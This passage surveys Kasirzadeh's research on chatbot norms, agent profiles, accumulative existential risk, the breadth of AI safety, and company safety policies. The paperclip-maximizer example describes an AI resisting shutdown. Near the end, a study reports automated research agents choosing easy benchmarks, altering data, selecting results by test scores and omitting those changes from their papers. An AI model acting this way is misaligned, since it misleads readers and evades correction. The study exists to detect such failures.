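It is harder to decide whose ideals count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that people contest these ideals "heavily – and appropriately". They call for public participation, as well as theory, to settle how to weigh them. They limit their claims to English and leave other languages and traditions to further research.

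But they do not leave everything to the public. They reject conventions of civility that, in some societies, have required people of low status to humble themselves, and they want chatbots to follow conventions that express real respect. They also find a minimum that rival theories of democracy share, which rules out insults, threats and the deliberate wrecking of public debate. This is a reasonable place to start, but it settles the question of equal standing, against anyone who rejects it, before the public discussion begins. Until someone organizes that discussion, the companies that build chatbots will choose the ideals by default.

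Monti, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, describes chatbots as "linguistic machines" that lack proper communicative agency and so influence people in a one-sided way. This is a problem for anyone who models a chat as cooperation between two parties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take no position on whether AI systems could have minds, and they deny that current chatbots are citizens or moral agents. Their norms can therefore be standards for designers without being duties of the chatbot. Such standards are enough to support most of their practical advice, but the chatbot's influence is still one-sided.

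The philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) have since taken up the topic in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*. They treat conversational norms as partly a matter of safety, because a misunderstanding can do harm when people use chatbots for health care, legal advice or help in a crisis.

### Four scales for AI agents

By 2025 companies were giving language models memory, web browsers and other tools, turning them into AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with some independence from their users. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and draw from them four properties, which they rate from 0 to 5.

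**Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale for it from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 1, the system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 5, it works without any oversight.

**Efficacy** is the ability to perceive and change an environment. The score combines the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment, such as a game, is the least consequential. In a "mediated" one, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical one, it moves objects itself. An agent that can only observe scores 0. For the others, the scores in the paper amount to

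$$E = i + e - 1$$

where $i$ is the impact, from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive), and $e$ is the environment, from 1 (simulated) to 3 (physical). An agent with little power over physical things thus scores 3, the same as one with complete control of a simulation.

**Goal complexity** runs from a single goal the agent pursues directly (1), through many subgoals it must balance and put in order (4), to goals it generates itself (5). **Generality** runs from one task, such as a single board game (1), to the whole range of human cognitive tasks (5).

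The four scores make up an agent's "profile". The paper's examples include a Waymo self-driving car and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, that could operate a browser and other software.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 3 | 2 |

The car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy because it drives itself among people, and nobody can undo a collision. Claude scores higher on generality because it could work in many fields, while the car can only drive.

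Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that each score should guide a different part of oversight. An agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, but one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy indicates how strict the safety requirements should be. Generality helps regulators decide whether rules for one industry are enough. Such rules might be enough for the car, but a general agent can carry problems from one part of society to another, a theme that also appears in Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk.

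The more complex an agent's goals are, the harder it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. People can test a simple summarizing program by comparing its summaries with human ones, but long plans with many trade-offs are more difficult to judge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend layered evaluation methods and research into models' internal reasoning. They also advise against full autonomy unless developers have contained the agent's effects, limited its capabilities and aligned it reliably.

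They present the profiles as a supplement to laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by overall risk. A profile can change when a developer adds a tool or memory, or puts the same model into a service with hundreds of millions of users. They therefore suggest reassessing each deployment regularly.

The efficacy scale classes environments as simulated, mediated or physical, but one of the paper's own examples fits none of these categories. An AI financial advisor that executes trades worth millions of dollars acts in a real market, with no person between it and the trade, and handles no physical objects. Much of what agents do online is similarly hard to place on the scale.

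The paper's two language model examples, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old by late 2026, and developers now run agents in large teams as well as alone. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention collusion and failed coordination among agents, but each of their profiles describes a single system. A team whose members all score 3 could need much closer oversight than any member would alone, so regulators would have to rate the team as well.

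### Testing models in five languages

Kasirzadeh has also worked on experiments about the values that language models express. For *CIVICS* (2024), Giada Pistilli, Kasirzadeh and colleagues assembled statements in five languages on immigration, LGBTQI rights, social welfare, disability rights and surrogacy. They tested several models whose weights anyone can download, measuring how likely each was to agree or disagree with a statement and, in a separate test, examining its longer written responses. The models differed in what they refused to answer, but refusals were more common for English or translated statements. Answers varied most on immigration, LGBTQI rights and social welfare.

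These results suggest that a model tested in one language may behave differently in another, which matters for the conversation paper because it is restricted to English. They do not test the paper's main claim, because the researchers asked models to react to separate statements without setting up a scientific, political or creative conversation, and evidence of how models respond cannot by itself show how they should respond.

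## What does she hold about AI risk and AI safety research?

The 2022 catalog of language model risks, which Kasirzadeh helped write, lists harms separately. In her work on existential risk, she considers what could happen if such harms combined. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its chance to thrive. People discussing AI usually separate it from "social" or "ethical" risks such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, told CNN that his worries about existential risk "are different" from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru.

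Kasirzadeh (2024) argues against this separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The paper came out as a preprint in January 2024 and later in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

### Two routes to catastrophe

A **decisive** AI existential risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers resources and stops people from switching it off so that it can make more paperclips, and humanity dies as a side effect.

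The **accumulative** hypothesis is that smaller AI-caused disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Both routes can end suddenly, but on the accumulative one the trigger causes collapse only because of earlier damage.

She uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to connected parts, grows, and may push the whole system past a tipping point. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

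| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing limited harm |
| Spread | Rapidly through nearly every part of society | Through particular clusters of connected institutions |
| Course | Fast loss of control | Slow loss of resilience, then a trigger |
| Her remedy | Central oversight of advanced AI | Many bodies that watch different sectors and share data |

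### The "perfect storm"

Her main illustration is the "perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

By then, deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and each successful manipulation leaves people more vulnerable to the next. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a document, or even a message from a friend, is genuine.

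Kasirzadeh describes a hypothetical future in which governments of all kinds watch their citizens, who censor themselves as a result. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, and automated trading makes markets less stable. AI systems also single out some groups for unfair scrutiny.

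Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already fragile markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order. Once-minor faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications make matters worse. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization may never recover.

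The scenario shows how the harms could reinforce one another, but many things have to go wrong in it, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is. The trigger is also far larger than the "modest perturbation" she says could be enough. Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated damage.

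### What follows for governance

For decisive risks, she recommends controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers, and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she recommends a system modeled on financial regulation, in which separate bodies would each monitor one sector, pool their data, and warn when the combined damage approached a dangerous level. She also wants safety researchers to study the build-up of social harms as seriously as superintelligence.

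Nobody yet knows which levels are dangerous. Kasirzadeh leaves that question to later research, and in her 2025 interview for Carnegie Mellon University she said she was still exploring the point at which minor risks "become systemic".

### Objections

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of civilizations before. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from the pandemic. But she also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, about accumulative *catastrophic* risk, and most of her advice on governance would still make sense if the collapse lasted decades instead of forever.

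She also answers the objection that accumulated effects are too complex to predict. She says the complexity is real, so a model that includes it is more realistic than the paperclip story, and regulators can use it to decide what to monitor. Her answer gives a reason to look for warning signs, but it doesn't show that anyone can find them in time.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) have since described a similar slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They cite her hypothesis as related work and suggest that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes things worse. People fight back against technologies that threaten them, as the Luddites did by breaking textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did by striking for rules on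 AI. Jedlička therefore finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

The criticism is partly right. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, temporary recoveries and resistance to surveillance, but opposition never changes how people use AI. Her best answer is that the hypothesis describes one possible path, and that successful resistance is one way of leaving it. Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safer, since conflict over AI could itself be highly disruptive.

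In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticize a paper by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne about the ways humanity might survive AI. In one, AI never becomes extremely powerful. In another, a serious accident frightens governments into banning dangerous research. Vredenburgh replies that weaker AI could still do accumulative damage, and that there may be no early accident to learn from. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' reserves shrank for years while the system still seemed able to absorb shocks. She therefore recommends testing the resilience of whole systems, as central banks now do with stress tests.

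Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that their model covers slow risks because it spans a long period. If weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, the three would still class those systems as powerful enough to be dangerous. This defends their classification, but it doesn't help a government notice the decline, so Vredenburgh's practical point still holds. That point also supports Kasirzadeh's view that the two types of risk need different remedies.

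### How broad is AI safety?

If social harms can become existential risks, AI safety has to cover both. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety research is already much broader than its public image. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers with other motivations, misleads the public, and turns skeptics against safety measures in general.

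They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, on November 1, 2023. They looked for papers on AI that used forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align" together with terms for designing, training, running or removing a system. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety-related motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk.

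| Type of risk, most common first | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A program misclassifies blurred images |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a model made a decision |
| System misspecification | Developers misjudge what a system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot breaks a safety limit while learning by trial and error |
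| Adversarial attacks | An attacker tampers with the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behavior | A system tampers with its own reward signal |

The few papers directly about existential risk belong to the last and smallest group. So the review does show that researchers have published many safety papers on ordinary failures.

The review cannot show what people in the field mostly care about, or which risks matter most. The search word "robust" brings in many papers on general machine learning, though requiring a safety motive removes some of them. The review also leaves out online forums such as LessWrong and most unpublished work from AI companies, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps and say they don't mean to play down existential risk. Their search also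 predates most work on today's language models and agents.

They see AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering, including aviation safety. Aircraft designers also want systems that keep working under unexpected conditions, and training AI agents in simulated worlds resembles training pilots in flight simulators. The comparison suits most of the risks in the table but is weaker for existential ones, because aviation engineers can learn from past crashes and near misses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to study.

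### The divide between ethics and safety

The two returned to the subject with a larger collection of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compare 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety, all retrieved by July 2025. They distinguish four ways in which researchers deal with the other field:

- **Radical confrontation:** they try to discredit it.
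- **Disengagement:** they do not discuss it in substance.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** they acknowledge it but pursue a separate agenda.
- **Critical bridging:** they work on shared problems while stating openly where they disagree.

A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Most papers (95.4%) fell under disengagement, and the other 163 were split between coexistence (72), bridging (59) and confrontation (32). Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%).

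The 95.4% probably exaggerates the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they measure silence about the other field, which a specialist paper on image recognition may have no reason to discuss. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model became substantial only after they had read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

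The fields overlap most often on value alignment. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers dealt with resistance to attacks, which 20% of the disengaged papers covered. Kasirzadeh and her co-author suggest five subjects for joint work: what safety tests can prove, who should have access to powerful models, how groups of AI systems behave, how the public can oversee companies racing each other, and how one safeguard may undermine another. For example, methods that reduce toxic language can make a model more biased against marginalized groups.

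They do not claim that bridging the divide is always best, because forced agreement could hide real conflicts of values. They also leave out funding and political outlook, which may be the main causes of the divide.

Kasirzadeh is also one of more than 90 authors, including Hinton, listed in the suggested citation for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The citation does not match authors to chapters, so it does not show that she wrote any particular part.

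### Measuring catastrophic risk

Kasirzadeh had already written about what safety tests can prove in a September 2024 article for Tech Policy Press, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). She examines the policies in which AI companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable, focusing on the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023.

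She treats the policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers it from things it can observe, such as test results, and assigns each model an "AI Safety Level". A good instrument is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to, and reliable, meaning that different evaluators get the same answer. She has six criticisms:

- The policy assesses models one at a time, although several models that are safe individually could do harm together.
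- It counts only disasters "directly caused" by a model, which leaves out, say, a war that follows an AI arms race.
- Its scale has no top. Anthropic loosely based the levels on American biosafety levels, which stop at four.
- It gives thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, without justifying those figures.
- It relies heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A pass shows only that these testers failed.
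- It does too little to hold a company responsible for rating a model too low.

The first two criticisms apply her accumulative hypothesis to company policy. She proposes revising these policies with a wider range of experts, making the policies part of regulation, and adding other frameworks to cover what they miss. At the higher levels, she would consider requiring developers to show that a model is safe, with wider safety margins, longer testing and gradual release.

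The demand to include indirect causes is hard to meet because a company would have to forecast politics and wars as well as test its model. Kasirzadeh admits that such forecasts would be enormously complex. A regulator that can see many companies' products is better placed to attempt them, which supports her proposal for regulation. Her detailed criticisms are of a 2023 document, so they may not apply to later policies.

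### When AI systems do the research

People assessing a scientific paper face a similar problem if an AI system designed and ran the experiments and wrote up the results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, released in September 2025, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source systems of this kind, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

The researchers invented a task that could not have been in the systems' training data. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from examples. The researchers looked for four failures.

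**Choosing convenient benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four of 20 test datasets, knowing the best previous score on each but not its difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it chose any datasets. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets, which made up 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when it was not shown the previous scores.

**Data leakage** occurs when a program sees the test answers while it is learning. To check for it, the researchers made 20% or 30% of the answers wrong, so that a program without access to them could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no leakage. The AI Scientist v2 did report scores of 100% in three of its 20 runs, but this was because it had replaced the data with its own or used only part of it. Both systems sometimes left such changes out of their papers.

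**Misusing metrics.** The systems could report either or both of two equally good measures of accuracy. One was

$$\text{SWA}=\frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{I}(y_i=\hat y_i)}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

Here $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in row $S_i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the predicted answer $\hat y_i$ matches the given answer $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. A correct answer on a row with four kinds of shape therefore counts four times as much as one on a row with a single kind. The other measure does the same with colors. Neither system seemed to choose between the measures based on which gave better results. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the color measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

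To test whether the systems select results after the fact, the researchers gave each one five finished experiments and let it choose the best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A careful researcher would not use test scores to choose. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation results 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it 31.5% of the time, down from 82.0%. The AI Scientist v2 also chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from zero.

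Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code for AI-generated research. They asked another language model to look for the four failures in sets of papers, half of which contained them. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The checker is useful for deciding which papers to examine more closely, but not for rejecting papers automatically. It caught 78% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If 10 papers in 100 were flawed, it would flag about 8 of the flawed papers and 27 of the sound ones.

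AI research systems have advanced greatly since September 2025, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The bias in selecting results is a partial exception, because it arose from giving the selection step access to the test scores. A more capable model would not necessarily fix that design.
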